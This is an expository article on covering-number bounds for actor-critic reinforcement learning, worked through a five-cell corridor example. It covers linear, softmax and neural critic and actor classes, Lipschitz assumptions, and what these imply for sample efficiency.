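# Covering-number bounds for actor-critic reinforcement learning and what they imply for sample efficiency

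## Actors, critics and why the size of a function class costs samples

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. An actor-critic algorithm learns both an actor and a critic from the same limited experience. The actor is the policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The critic is an estimate of the reward that will follow an action. Bounds on how much experience is enough depend on the size of two function classes: the set F of possible critics and the set Π of possible policies. Most such classes are infinite, so theorists measure them by a covering number, roughly the number of functions that remain when near-duplicates count as one.

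### A ten-step task

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2025) uses MDPs that have a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

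As an example, suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and has H = 10 steps. At each step it tries to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.9; if it fails or a wall blocks it, the robot stays where it is. Cell 5 holds a charger, and the robot gets reward 1 for each step it begins there and 0 for every other step.

The Q-function of a policy π, written Qₕ(s, a), is the expected total reward from step h onwards if the robot takes action a in state s and follows π after that. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next reward and everything later:

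Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + the expected value of Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. Anyone who knows the transition rule can solve the equation backwards from the last step. Let π be "always go right". At step 10 the Q-value is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. At step 9, going right from cell 4 is worth 0.9, the chance of reaching the charger in time for the last reward, and going right in cell 5 is worth 2. At step 8, going right from cell 4 is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89. Going left from there, and right ever after, is worth only 0.09.

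If a′ is instead the best available action, the solution is the optimal Q-function, Q*. The right-hand side of the equation defines the Bellman operator, which takes any value function f and returns the immediate reward plus the expected next-step value under f. The Bellman error is the difference between f and what the operator returns. A critic that assigns 1.5 to "step 8, cell 4, right" while its step 9 values are correct has a Bellman error of −0.39 there.

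This corridor needs no function class because a table can hold all 100 numbers, one for each combination of five cells, two actions and ten steps. If the robot received a camera picture instead of a cell number, there would be far more possible pictures than rows in any table. The critic would then have to be a function that gives sensible values for pictures that were not in its training data. If the critic is a neural network, F is the set of all functions the network can compute as its weights vary. A second network defines the actor's class Π in the same way.

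### The actor-critic loop

Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a paper from 1999, explained the case for having both parts. Methods with only an actor estimate from simulated episodes which way to adjust the policy. These estimates can vary widely, and each new one starts from scratch, so nothing accumulates. Methods with only a critic may approximate the value function well and still offer no reliable guarantee for the policy that results. The combined loop runs like this:

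1. The actor acts, and the program records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. The critic changes so that its value for each recorded state and action moves closer to the recorded reward plus its own value at the next state.
3. The actor changes so that actions with high critic values become more probable, and the loop starts again.

Konda and Tsitsiklis had the actor change more slowly than the critic, so that the policy looks almost stationary while the critic estimates its value. They proved that the gradient of the performance measure goes to zero, or close to it, as the number of updates goes to infinity. This result doesn't tell us how many samples the algorithm needs. To find that, we have to look at what can go wrong in step 2 with a finite amount of data.

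### Why a good fit is weak evidence

In step 2, the algorithm selects a critic from F because its loss on the recorded data is low. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of critic f on n recorded transitions and L(f) its true average loss. If f is fixed before the data are collected, L̂(f) is an unbiased estimate of L(f). The critic with the lowest L̂ is chosen using the same data, so its L̂ tends to underestimate its true loss.

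Suppose there are 1,000 critics, each of which predicts whether the robot will end an episode at the charger no better than a coin toss, with mistakes independent of the others'. If we test them on ten episodes, a particular critic gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one of the thousand does so is 62%. So an algorithm that keeps the critic with the best fit will usually choose one with a perfect record and a true error rate of one half.

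Kandasamy's lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory* distinguish pointwise from uniform convergence. Pointwise convergence means that, for each f separately, the measured loss L̂(f) is within ε of the true loss L(f) with probability at least 1 − δ. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, L̂(f) is within ε of L(f) for every f in the class at once. Only uniform convergence covers a critic chosen using the data. When it holds, the critic f̂ with the lowest measured loss has a true loss within 2ε of the best in the class. This is because, for any other critic f, the true loss of f̂ is at most ε above its measured loss, which is no higher than the measured loss of f, which is at most ε above the true loss of f.

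In reinforcement learning, the selection happens a second time in step 3, where it can do more damage. Jamieson's lecture slides *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describe a state that appears only a few times in the data. The estimate for that state is noisy, and the noise can make the state look rewarding. A policy that maximises estimated reward will then pass through the state to collect what Jamieson calls "phantom" reward. Maximising over policies is in effect a search for overestimates, and one bad overestimate may be enough to produce a poor policy.

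### The bound for a finite class

Suppose first that F has finitely many members, |F| of them, and that the quantity being averaged always lies in a range of width B. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives for one fixed f

P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²).

The union bound is the plain fact that the probability of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Adding over the class, the probability that any f at all is off by ε or more is at most 2|F| exp(−2nε²/B²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size at which uniform convergence holds:

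n ≥ B² ln(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

The slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* give the same formula for losses between 0 and 1. With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one fixed function needs 185 samples, a class of 1,000 functions needs 530, and a class of a million needs 876. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the class size, so each further factor of 1,000 adds about 345 samples, and even a class of 10¹⁰⁰ functions needs only 11,698.

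The number of samples needed depends much more on the range B than on the size of the class. Ten rewards between 0 and 1 add up to a return between 0 and 10, so B = 10. (In the corridor no return exceeds 6, since the robot reaches the charger at step 5 at the earliest, but this limit doesn't hold for ten-step tasks in general.) Estimating returns to within 0.1 therefore takes a hundred times as much data as it would with B = 1, or 52,984 samples for 1,000 functions. Allowing an error of 1 brings the number back to 530. This is partly why reinforcement learning bounds contain powers of the horizon H.

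Hoeffding's inequality in this form requires independent samples, but successive transitions in one episode depend on each other. In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) assume that the dataset consists of independent transitions, which they call a standard simplification. To make the assumption hold literally, one can keep a single transition from each episode, but this discards nine tenths of the corridor data.

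The logarithm appears because each sample counts as evidence about every function in the class. For critics this is nearly automatic, since anyone can compute the loss of any f on any recorded transition. It is harder for policies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, pointed out that episodes run under one policy may provide little information about another, because the two soon choose different actions. Running separate episodes for each policy makes the number of episodes proportional to |Π|. Their remedy needs a simulator. With two actions available, they try both from the starting state, then both from each state reached, and so on down to the last step. Every policy follows a path through the resulting tree, so one tree can be used to evaluate them all.

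Suppose we divide returns in the corridor by 10, so that B = 1, and compare a million policies. Evaluating them separately takes 876 episodes per policy, or 8.76 billion simulated steps in total. With trees, 876 trees are enough for all the policies. Each tree has 2,046 simulated transitions, for a total of about 1.8 million. But the tree doubles in size with every extra step, so the method is impractical at a horizon of 50. Much of the later theory of critics aims to keep the logarithmic dependence on the number of policies without this exponential growth in the horizon.

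### Covers in place of counts

A neural network with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many functions, so ln(2|F|/δ) is infinite. But most of these functions differ by amounts too small to matter. A ρ-cover of F is a finite set of functions such that every f in F lies within distance ρ of one of them. The covering number N(ρ) is the size of the smallest such set, and its natural logarithm is the log covering number, or metric entropy. The most common distance is the sup-norm distance, the largest gap between two functions over all states and actions.

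The finite-class argument carries over in three moves. Pick any f and let g be the nearest member of the cover. Suppose that the loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in the prediction. (K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.) Then

|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ |L̂(f) − L̂(g)| + |L̂(g) − L(g)| + |L(g) − L(f)| ≤ Kρ + |L̂(g) − L(g)| + Kρ.

The middle term involves only the finitely many functions in the cover, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound control it with N(ρ) in place of |F|. Using the cover adds an error of 2Kρ. Kandasamy's slides apply this argument to linear regression with ρ = ε/(4K), so that the cover adds ε/2 and the other ε/2 is left for sampling error. This gives n ≥ 2B² ln(2N(ρ)/δ)/ε².

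In a simple infinite case, the critic predicts the same constant w between 0 and 1 for every input, the outcome y also lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is |y − w|, so B = K = 1. With ε = 0.1 the radius is 0.025, and 20 constants spaced 0.05 apart form a cover. The formula gives 1,337 samples, even though the class has uncountably many members. Splitting ε evenly between covering error and chance uses more samples than necessary here. With a radius ten times smaller, the cover grows to 200 constants, but the covering error shrinks to 0.005, which leaves 0.095 for chance, and 498 samples are enough. A finer cover increases ln N(ρ) only slightly when N(ρ) grows as a power of 1/ρ, as it does for classes with a fixed number of parameters. For some richer classes ln N(ρ) itself grows as a power of 1/ρ, so the choice of radius determines how fast the error shrinks as samples are added.

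A cover can also be defined relative to the data. Two critics that agree on all n recorded transitions but disagree widely about an image the camera never took are identical on the sample and far apart in the sup-norm. A sample-based cover requires closeness only at the recorded points, measured by the largest or average gap, so it is never larger than the sup-norm cover at the same radius and can be far smaller. It is also harder to use. Its members depend on the data, so the union bound doesn't apply directly, and proofs get around this by comparing the sample with an imaginary second one. The closeness it guarantees also holds only at the recorded points, whereas an actor that changes during learning reaches other points. Actor-critic analyses often use sup-norm covers instead; for example, *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) measures its critic class by sup-norm covering numbers.

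The same literature also measures the size of a function class by its pseudo-dimension and its Rademacher complexity. The pseudo-dimension of a class of real-valued functions is the largest number of points that can each be given a fixed threshold so that functions in the class produce every possible pattern of values above and below the thresholds. To compute Rademacher complexity, assign random plus and minus signs to n sampled points, find the highest correlation any function in the class achieves with those signs, and average this over the random signs.

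With an actor as well as a critic, the sizes of the two classes multiply. A thousand critics and a thousand policies make a million pairs, and the finite-class bound rises from 530 samples to 876. Covering numbers multiply in the same way. The value of a state is the average of the critic's values, weighted by the actor's action probabilities. Moving the critic by Δ/2 moves this average by at most Δ/2. Critic values never exceed H, so moving the action probabilities by a total of Δ/(2H) also moves the average by at most Δ/2. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore bounds the log covering number of the combined class at radius Δ by that of the critic class at Δ/2 plus that of the policy class at Δ/(2H). In the ten-step task with Δ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 for the critic and 0.005 for the actor.

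### What the class must contain and what the data must cover

Learning from a small function class takes few samples, but the class is useless if it contains nothing close to the target function. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the target, here Q*. This is often enough in supervised learning, but Jiang and Xie stress that it often isn't in reinforcement learning, because the critic learns from targets built from its own estimates. The usual further assumption is Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman operator to any critic in F gives a function that is also in F, or in a stated auxiliary class G.

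Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to F never destroys realizability but can destroy completeness. The class whose only member is Q* is complete, since the operator maps Q* to itself. If we add one wrong critic f, completeness also requires the image of f, then the image of that image, and so on. A bigger network therefore makes realizability more likely, but not necessarily completeness.

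The remaining assumption concerns the data. On-policy data come from the current policy, while off-policy data are reused from earlier policies or another source. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often a target policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. Suppose a robot moving at random collected the corridor data and the target policy is "always go right". At step 5 the target policy is in cell 5 and goes right with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The random robot does the same with probability 0.45⁴ × 0.5, about 0.02. The ratio is 32, and no other pair at any step has a higher one. For a method that reweights whole episodes and ignores that many routes lead to the same state, the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Chen and Jiang's definition takes the maximum over all policies, and their sample bounds grow in proportion to C. Other results only require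 the data to cover a single good policy.

Fresh data don't remove the problem. An actor that goes right one time in ten reaches the charger by step 5 in about one episode in 15,000, so its own experience contains almost no information about the reward there. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) notes that existing guarantees for policy gradient methods, which adjust the actor directly toward higher reward, require data that already cover the relevant states. Without such data, an algorithm has to explore deliberately.

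Theorists measure how efficiently an algorithm learns in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of transitions or episodes sufficient to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of optimal. Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with the optimal policy. In the corridor, the optimal policy earns 5.56 per episode on average and a random one earns 0.54, so 100 episodes of the random policy give a regret of about 500. If regret over T episodes is at most c√T, the average regret per episode is at most c/√T, which falls to ε once T reaches c²/ε². A policy drawn at random from those the algorithm played then falls short of optimal by at most ε in expectation. This is why regret bounds of order √T usually appear together with sample complexities of order 1/ε².

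## Computing the covering numbers of critic and actor classes

A sample bound requires a value for ln N(ρ), but finding the smallest cover of a class directly is rarely possible. An upper bound is enough, because a cover with too many members still gives a valid, though larger, sample size. When finitely many parameters describe the class, the standard way to get an upper bound is to cover the set of parameters in Euclidean space and work out how much a function can change when its parameters change slightly.

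Suppose that a vector w of p numbers fixes each function f_w, and that for every state s and action a

|f_w(s, a) − f_v(s, a)| ≤ Λ ‖w − v‖.

Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from parameter vectors w to functions. If a finite set of vectors has a member within ρ/Λ of every permitted w, the corresponding functions form a ρ-cover of the class in the sup-norm.

To count the vectors, we assume the permitted w fill a ball of radius R. We pick points in the ball one at a time, each more than r away from all earlier ones, until no more can be added. Every point of the ball is then within r of a chosen point, because otherwise we could have added it. Balls of radius r/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2. Volume grows as the p-th power of the radius, so there are at most (1 + 2R/r)^p chosen points.

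### Linear critics

A linear critic describes each state-action pair by p fixed numbers, its features φ(s, a), and predicts the weighted sum φ(s, a)·w. If the feature vector has length at most 1, moving w by some distance moves the prediction by no more than that distance, so Λ = 1 and

ln N(ρ) ≤ p ln(1 + 2R/ρ).

With p = 10, R = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 10 ln 201, or about 53. It is fairly tight. If the features point in every direction, the sup-norm distance between two critics equals the distance between their weight vectors. The N balls of radius ρ that cover the weight ball of radius R must then have at least its volume in total, so ln N(ρ) ≥ p ln(R/ρ), which is about 46 here.

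The bound grows linearly with the number of parameters, but only logarithmically with the weight limit R and the inverse of the cover radius ρ. Going from ten features to twenty doubles the bound from 53 to 106. With ten features, halving ρ or doubling R adds only about 7.

### From softmax scores to action probabilities

When the set of actions is finite, an actor typically computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. In a log-linear actor, the score is x(s, a)·θ, where x is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1 and θ is a vector of learned weights. Moving θ by a distance ε changes each score by at most ε. But the value of a state depends on the probabilities, so the cover has to control how much they change.

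*Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* has a short proof of the link. Let the scores move in a straight line from v′ to v as t goes from 0 to 1, and let η be the largest change in any score. Differentiating the softmax shows that the probability of action a changes at the rate

π_t(a) × (change in the score of a − average change in score under π_t).

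The average appears because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities alone. Neither term in the brackets exceeds η in size, so the absolute rates, added over all actions, come to at most 2η. Integrating over t gives

Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| ≤ 2 maxₐ |v(a) − v′(a)|.

The factor 2 could be replaced by 1, because a quantity that stays between −η and η differs from its mean by at most η on average. In the corridor, suppose both actions have score 0. Raising the score of "right" by 0.05 and lowering that of "left" by 0.05 changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.525 and 0.475. The total change is 0.05, half the lemma's bound of 0.1.

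### The class of state values

State values depend on both the critic and the actor, so the class to cover contains one function for each critic-actor pair. Lemma 6.1 of *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* bounds the size of this class. The critic in that paper keeps M linear functions, each trained with its own random noise, and takes their maximum so that its estimates err on the high side, which encourages exploration. It then clips the maximum to between 0 and the number of remaining steps. If each of the M functions changes by at most r, the maximum also changes by at most r, both before and after clipping.

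As the previous section explained, covering the state values at radius Δ takes a critic cover at Δ/2 and a policy cover at Δ/(2H). For the critic this means covering M weight balls. For the actor, the softmax inequality halves the radius again, so θ needs a cover at radius Δ/(4H). Putting both into the ball formula, with p_c critic features, p_a actor features and weight limits R_c and R_a, gives the lemma:

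ln N(Δ) ≤ M p_c ln(1 + 4R_c/Δ) + p_a ln(1 + 8H R_a/Δ).

With M = 1, ten features in each class, both weight limits 10, H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the critic's term is 10 ln 401, about 60, and the actor's is 10 ln 8,001, about 90, for a total of about 150. The actor's term is larger, despite the equal number of features, because an error in the probabilities gets multiplied by values as large as H. With the tighter softmax constant, the actor's term would be 83.

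The bound applies to one step of the episode. Each step has its own parameters, and a union bound over all ten steps adds only ln 10, about 2.3. If the algorithm fixes the actor before collecting the data, the actor's term disappears and the critic's cover needs only radius Δ, which brings the total back to 53.

Δ = 0.1 is a choice. The paper's off-policy analysis sets Δ = H/T for T episodes because the covering error accumulates over episodes. For 10,000 episodes, Δ is 0.001, and this hundredfold finer cover increases the total by about 60%, from 150 to 242.

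The weight limit R_a can also be derived rather than assumed. Because the critic's values never exceed H, each update can move the actor's weights only a limited distance, and the paper adds up these distances to get the limit. The limit also depends on how evenly the state-action pairs used to fit the actor spread over the feature directions. With two actions, 10,000 episodes, exact fitting and the best possible spread for ten features, it is about 1,180. Using 1,180 instead of 10 raises the actor's term at Δ = 0.001 from 136 to 184. A log-linear actor keeps the same number of weights throughout, whereas the statistical complexity of a policy built from all past critics can grow with the number of iterations, as *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) notes.

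Exploration can add much more to the bound than either of these. The theory behind the noisy critic requires M to grow roughly in proportion to the number of critic features, so its term grows with the square of that number. With M = 10, the critic alone has a bound of 530 at radius 0.1. The more common alternative adds an explicit bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs, determined by a 10 × 10 matrix. The bonus contains a square root, which can change sharply near zero, so the matrix needs a cover whose radius shrinks as Δ². In the paper's bound, with the smallest bonus coefficient its analysis permits, this matrix contributes about 1,690 at radius 0.1, far more than the ten weights of the linear prediction.

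### Neural critics

A neural critic has no fixed features. Take one with 23 inputs, say 17 sensor readings and 6 motor commands, two hidden layers of 256 units and a single output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up together with a learned constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each unit in the first layer has 23 weights and a bias, each unit in the second has 256 weights and a bias, and so does the output:

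24 × 256 + 257 × 256 + 257 = 6,144 + 65,792 + 257 = 72,193 parameters.

The method is the same as before, except that Λ now takes more work to calculate. Let the inputs and all the parameters lie between −1 and 1, and suppose every parameter changes by at most η. A unit in the first layer adds up 24 terms that each change by at most η, so its value changes by at most 24η. A unit in the second layer has 256 inputs, each changing by at most 24η and multiplied by a weight of size at most 1, which contributes up to 6,144η. Because those inputs are themselves at most 24, the changes to the weights contribute up to another 256 × 24η, and the change to the bias adds up to η, for a total of 12,289η. The same calculation for the output gives 4,719,105η. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so it doesn't add to these bounds.

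For a cover of radius 0.1 we therefore need η = 0.1/4,719,105. Grid values spaced 2η apart put every number between −1 and 1 within η of the grid, which takes about 47 million values per parameter. Their logarithm is 17.67, and

ln N(0.1) ≤ 72,193 × 17.67 ≈ 1.28 million.

*Generalization Bounds and Statistical Guarantees for Multi-Task and Multiple Operator Learning* (2026) goes through the same two stages, an induction on depth for the difference between two networks and then a grid over the permitted parameters. For a network with D inputs, L hidden layers of W units, and parameters between −R and R (with R at least 1), the argument gives roughly

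ln N(ρ) ≈ p [ L ln(RW) + ln((L + 1)DR/ρ) ].

Each extra layer can multiply an earlier error by RW, so the error can grow exponentially with depth. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) finds the same growth in its bound on the Lipschitz constant. Taking the logarithm reduces this growth to the term L ln(RW). A third hidden layer of 256 units raises Λ from 4.7 million to 1.6 billion, but the logarithmic factor per parameter only rises from 17.67 to 23.50. Most of the increase in the total comes from the 65,792 new parameters.

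| Choice for the neural critic | Bound on ln N |
|---|---|
| Parameters within ±1, radius 0.1 | 1.28 million |
| Radius 0.01 instead | 1.44 million |
| Parameters within ±10 instead | 1.77 million |
| A third hidden layer of 256 units | 3.24 million |
| At most 5% of parameters nonzero | 0.10 million |

The weights need a limit because a grid over an unbounded range would need infinitely many points. Gradient descent doesn't impose one by itself, so applying the bound requires either enforcing a limit during training or using a union bound over a series of growing limits.

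The last row is for sparse networks, in which at most 3,610 parameters are nonzero and training determines which ones. There are at most 72,193^3,610 ways to choose them, which adds about 11.2 per nonzero parameter to the 17.67 for its value. The total is about 104,000, a twelfth of the dense figure. *Optimality and Adaptivity of Deep Neural Features for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) uses this argument for sigmoid networks, which replace ReLU with a smooth function whose values lie between 0 and 1. However, ordinary training produces few exact zeros, so the smaller bound applies to a class that most practitioners don't use.

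Clipping the critic's output does not increase ln N, and it limits the range of the loss. Without clipping, this critic could output values as large as 1.57 million even with all parameters within ±1, in a task where no return exceeds 10. Sample bounds depend on the square of the loss range, so an unclipped critic's range would make them useless long before its covering number did.

Theorists can also restrict the class directly. *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses sigmoid critics, limits the size of each parameter and the number of nonzero ones, and allows only networks whose outputs stay within twice the largest possible return. If the definition requires the members of a cover to belong to the class, some grid points may no longer qualify. Covering the larger class at half the radius and replacing each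 outside point with a nearby member of the restricted class fixes this. For the 72,193-parameter critic, this adds about 50,000, or 4%, to the bound on the log covering number.

The product argument for state values also works for nonlinear functions. Suppose the set of actions is finite and a second network of the same layout computes the actor's scores. (With continuous actions, the argument also needs the critic to be smooth in the action.) At Δ = 0.1 and H = 10, the critic needs radius 0.05, which adds 1.33 million to the bound on the log covering number, and the scores need radius 0.0025, which adds 1.54 million. The total is 2.87 million, compared with 150 for the linear pair.

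A published formula can be much looser than the hand calculation because of the factor that multiplies the logarithm. In the bound for smooth activations in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), this factor is 2(L + D)W², a convenient substitute for the parameter count. For the layout above, it exceeds 3 million, more than forty times the actual count of 72,193. This is harmless in a proof about rates, but it would distort a numerical estimate.

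### Can a better count shrink the number?

Different parameters can give the same function, so counting parameters overstates the size of the class. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) removes both kinds of duplicate. Every hidden unit has one free scale, so the exponent of 1/ρ falls from p to p minus the number of hidden units. The W units in each layer can be reordered, so the bound also falls by a factor of W! per layer. The paper also proves a matching lower bound on the exponent, so the exponent cannot be reduced further for a fixed network.

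For the critic above, the exponent falls from 72,193 to 71,681, and the orderings contribute a divisor of (256!)². These reductions make the covering number smaller by a factor of about 10^6,100. But a sample bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, which falls by about 14,000 out of more than a million, or less than 1%. As the authors point out, both reductions become minor in wide networks. They matter most in narrow ones. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the exponent falls by nearly a third.

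The explicit constants matter more than the exponent at this scale. With parameters within ±1 and ρ = 0.1, the formula of Deng and colleagues gives 1.64 million for the critic, which is worse than the 1.28 million from the hand calculation. Their theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, and the quantity inside its logarithm is 184 times larger. Its smaller exponent would give a better bound only at radii below about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The theorem establishes how the covering number behaves as ρ goes to zero, but the simple grid gives a better bound at ρ = 0.1.

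Covering numbers also grow with depth. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) proves a lower bound of order W²L ln((W + 1)^L/ρ) on the log covering number of networks with weights up to 1 and both width and depth at least 60. Such a network has about W²L parameters, so the bound is of the order of the parameter count times a logarithm that grows linearly with L. A critic with two hidden layers is too shallow for the theorem, but the result rules out a general proof that removes depth from the logarithm for this kind of class.

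### Norm-based bounds and the pseudo-dimension

Other measures of a network's complexity, whose history Deng and colleagues trace, avoid the weight limit or the parameter count. Harvey and co-workers in 2017, and Peter Bartlett and co-workers in 2019, bounded the pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters and L layers by a constant times pL ln p, and a lower bound of nearly the same size shows that little improvement is possible. The bound holds for weights of any size, because the pseudo-dimension depends only on which patterns above and below the thresholds the network can produce. For the critic above, with L = 2, pL ln p is about 1.6 million before the constant. Converting the pseudo-dimension bound into a log covering number multiplies it by a factor of order ln(1/ρ). The resulting cover measures average distances, so it doesn't give the sup-norm control that the state-value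 argument used.

Another line of work, also from around 2017, developed norm-based bounds, which limit the norms of whole weight matrices and can be almost independent of the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues' 2017 bound on the log covering number has the form c/ρ², where c grows with the squared product of the matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Lin and Zhang improved the dependence on ρ to ρ^(−1/2) in 2019. Both results apply to networks without biases and use covers measured on the sample.

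At ρ = 0.1, the 2017 form gives a smaller bound than the hand calculation for our critic only if c is below about 12,800. If three weight matrices can each stretch a vector fivefold, the squared product of their spectral norms is already 15,625. Norm-based bounds are therefore useful when training keeps these norms small and a coarse radius is enough. As ρ shrinks, 1/ρ² grows much faster than ln(1/ρ), so counting parameters eventually gives the smaller bound.

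*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two ideas to bound covering numbers for fully connected networks whose weight matrices have low or approximately low rank. A 256 × 256 matrix of rank 10 has 5,020 degrees of freedom, compared with 65,536 at full rank. If the critic's middle matrix had that rank, the whole network would have 11,677 degrees of freedom instead of 72,193. The paper measures distance by the root mean square difference at the sampled points, so its covers don't directly help with an actor that moves away from the sample.

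## Checking the Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions

The covering argument for state values compared two actors by the total change in their action probabilities, which works for a finite set of actions but fails for continuous ones. If one actor sets a motor to 0.500 and another sets it to 0.501, they put all their probability on different actions, so the total change is 2, the largest possible, even though the motor moves almost identically. A proof can use this similarity only if close actions have close values, which is a Lipschitz condition on the critic. Related conditions come up again when a policy runs for many steps, and in checking whether the true Q-function is smooth enough for the critic class to contain it.

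### Evaluating the critic at the actor's action

Suppose the actor is deterministic and outputs a vector π(s) of d_A numbers. Under critic f, the value of state s is f(s, π(s)). Suppose also that every critic in F satisfies

|f(s, a) − f(s, a′)| ≤ L ‖a − a′‖,

where the norm adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates. Take a policy π_k from a cover of Π that stays within ρ/(2L) of π at every state, and a critic f_j from a cover of F that stays within ρ/2 of f. Then

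|f(s, π(s)) − f_j(s, π_k(s))| ≤ |f(s, π(s)) − f(s, π_k(s))| + |f(s, π_k(s)) − f_j(s, π_k(s))| ≤ L · ρ/(2L) + ρ/2 = ρ.

The first term on the right changes the action and keeps the critic, so the Lipschitz condition controls it. The second changes the critic and keeps the action, so the critic cover controls it. The log covering number of the class of state values at radius ρ is therefore at most

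ln N_Π(ρ/(2L)) + ln N_F(ρ/2).

If the actor adds noise from a fixed distribution to its output, the bound still holds, because averaging over the noise cannot increase the gap.

For the neural critic of the previous section, with 23 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and all parameters within ±1, L can be as large as 65,536. A change of total size t in the action moves each first-layer unit by at most t, each second-layer unit by at most 256t and the output by at most 256²t. Suppose the actor is a network with 17 sensor inputs, the same hidden layers and six outputs, which makes 71,942 parameters. Repeating the grid calculation at ρ = 0.1 gives the actor a log covering number of at most 1.43 million if L = 1 and 2.23 million if L = 65,536. The critic adds 1.33 million. Raising L from 1 to 65,536 therefore increases the total by less than a third, because the bound depends on the logarithm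 of L. Training can also keep L down by limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices. If each of the three matrices stretches a vector at most fivefold, then L ≤ 125.

Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007) proved the lemma in this form in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*. Each round of fitted Q-iteration fits a new critic to the recorded rewards plus the old critic's value at the next state, usually under the best action there. With infinitely many actions, taking the maximum over actions can turn a simple class of critics into one with infinite pseudo-dimension. For example, suppose all the finite sets of states are numbered S₁, S₂ and so on, and critic i equals 1 when the state is in Sᵢ and the action is i, and 0 otherwise. This class has pseudo-dimension 1. But the maximum of critic i over actions equals 1 exactly on Sᵢ, so the maxima can fit any pattern of zeros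 and ones on any number of states, and no amount of data guarantees that their sample averages are all close to their true means.

Their remedy was to replace the maximum by a search through a restricted class Π for the policy whose actions have the highest average value over the sampled states. They remarked that the result "might well be called a fitted actor-critic algorithm", which is a fair description: the regression is the critic's step and the search is the actor's. They imposed these capacity conditions:

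- All critics are bounded by the same constant, and all are Lipschitz in the action with the same L.
- The critic class has a finite pseudo-dimension V_F.
- Each coordinate of the action, as a function of the state, has a finite pseudo-dimension over Π. V_Π is the sum over coordinates.

The log covering number of the state values then grows as (V_F + V_Π) ln((L + 1)/ρ). Each regression involves an old critic, a new critic and a policy, so the dimension in the final bound is 2V_F + V_Π.

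They measured distance by the average gap at the sampled states. The critic is evaluated at actions the actor would choose, which may not occur in the data, so they covered the policies first and then covered the critics separately at the state-action pairs that each policy in the cover selects. The pseudo-dimension bound is the same for every set of points, so it doesn't matter which pairs these are.

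L also has a larger effect on their result, because the regression controls the critic's error averaged over all actions, whereas the actor may choose the single action where the error is largest. Suppose the action is one number between 0 and 1 and the error reaches a height h at some action. An L-Lipschitz error cannot drop to zero within a distance of less than h/L, so its graph lies above a triangle of height h and base h/L. Unless the action range cuts that triangle off, the average error is at least h²/(2L), which gives h ≤ √(2L × average error). An average error of 0.01 therefore allows a peak of 0.14 if L = 1 and 1.4 if L = 100. With d_A action coordinates, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the square root becomes a root of order d_A + 1.

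That root carries over to the main theorem of Antos and colleagues. Apart from logarithms and approximation error, the bound on the final policy's loss shrinks as N^(−1/4) raised to the power 1/(d_A + 1), where N is the length of the recorded trajectory. With six motor commands this is N^(−1/28), so halving the bound takes about 270 million times as much data. The fourth root arises because the proof bounds the squared error by a multiple of N^(−1/2). The factor 1/(d_A + 1) in the exponent arises because the theorem allows any Lipschitz error function, including one with a narrow spike exactly at the actions the actor chooses.

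### Running a policy for many steps

In that analysis, the actor acts once per transition and the critic accounts for everything after that. A method that evaluates a policy by its simulated returns has to apply the policy at every step, to states that the policy's earlier actions produced. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) works out what this requires.

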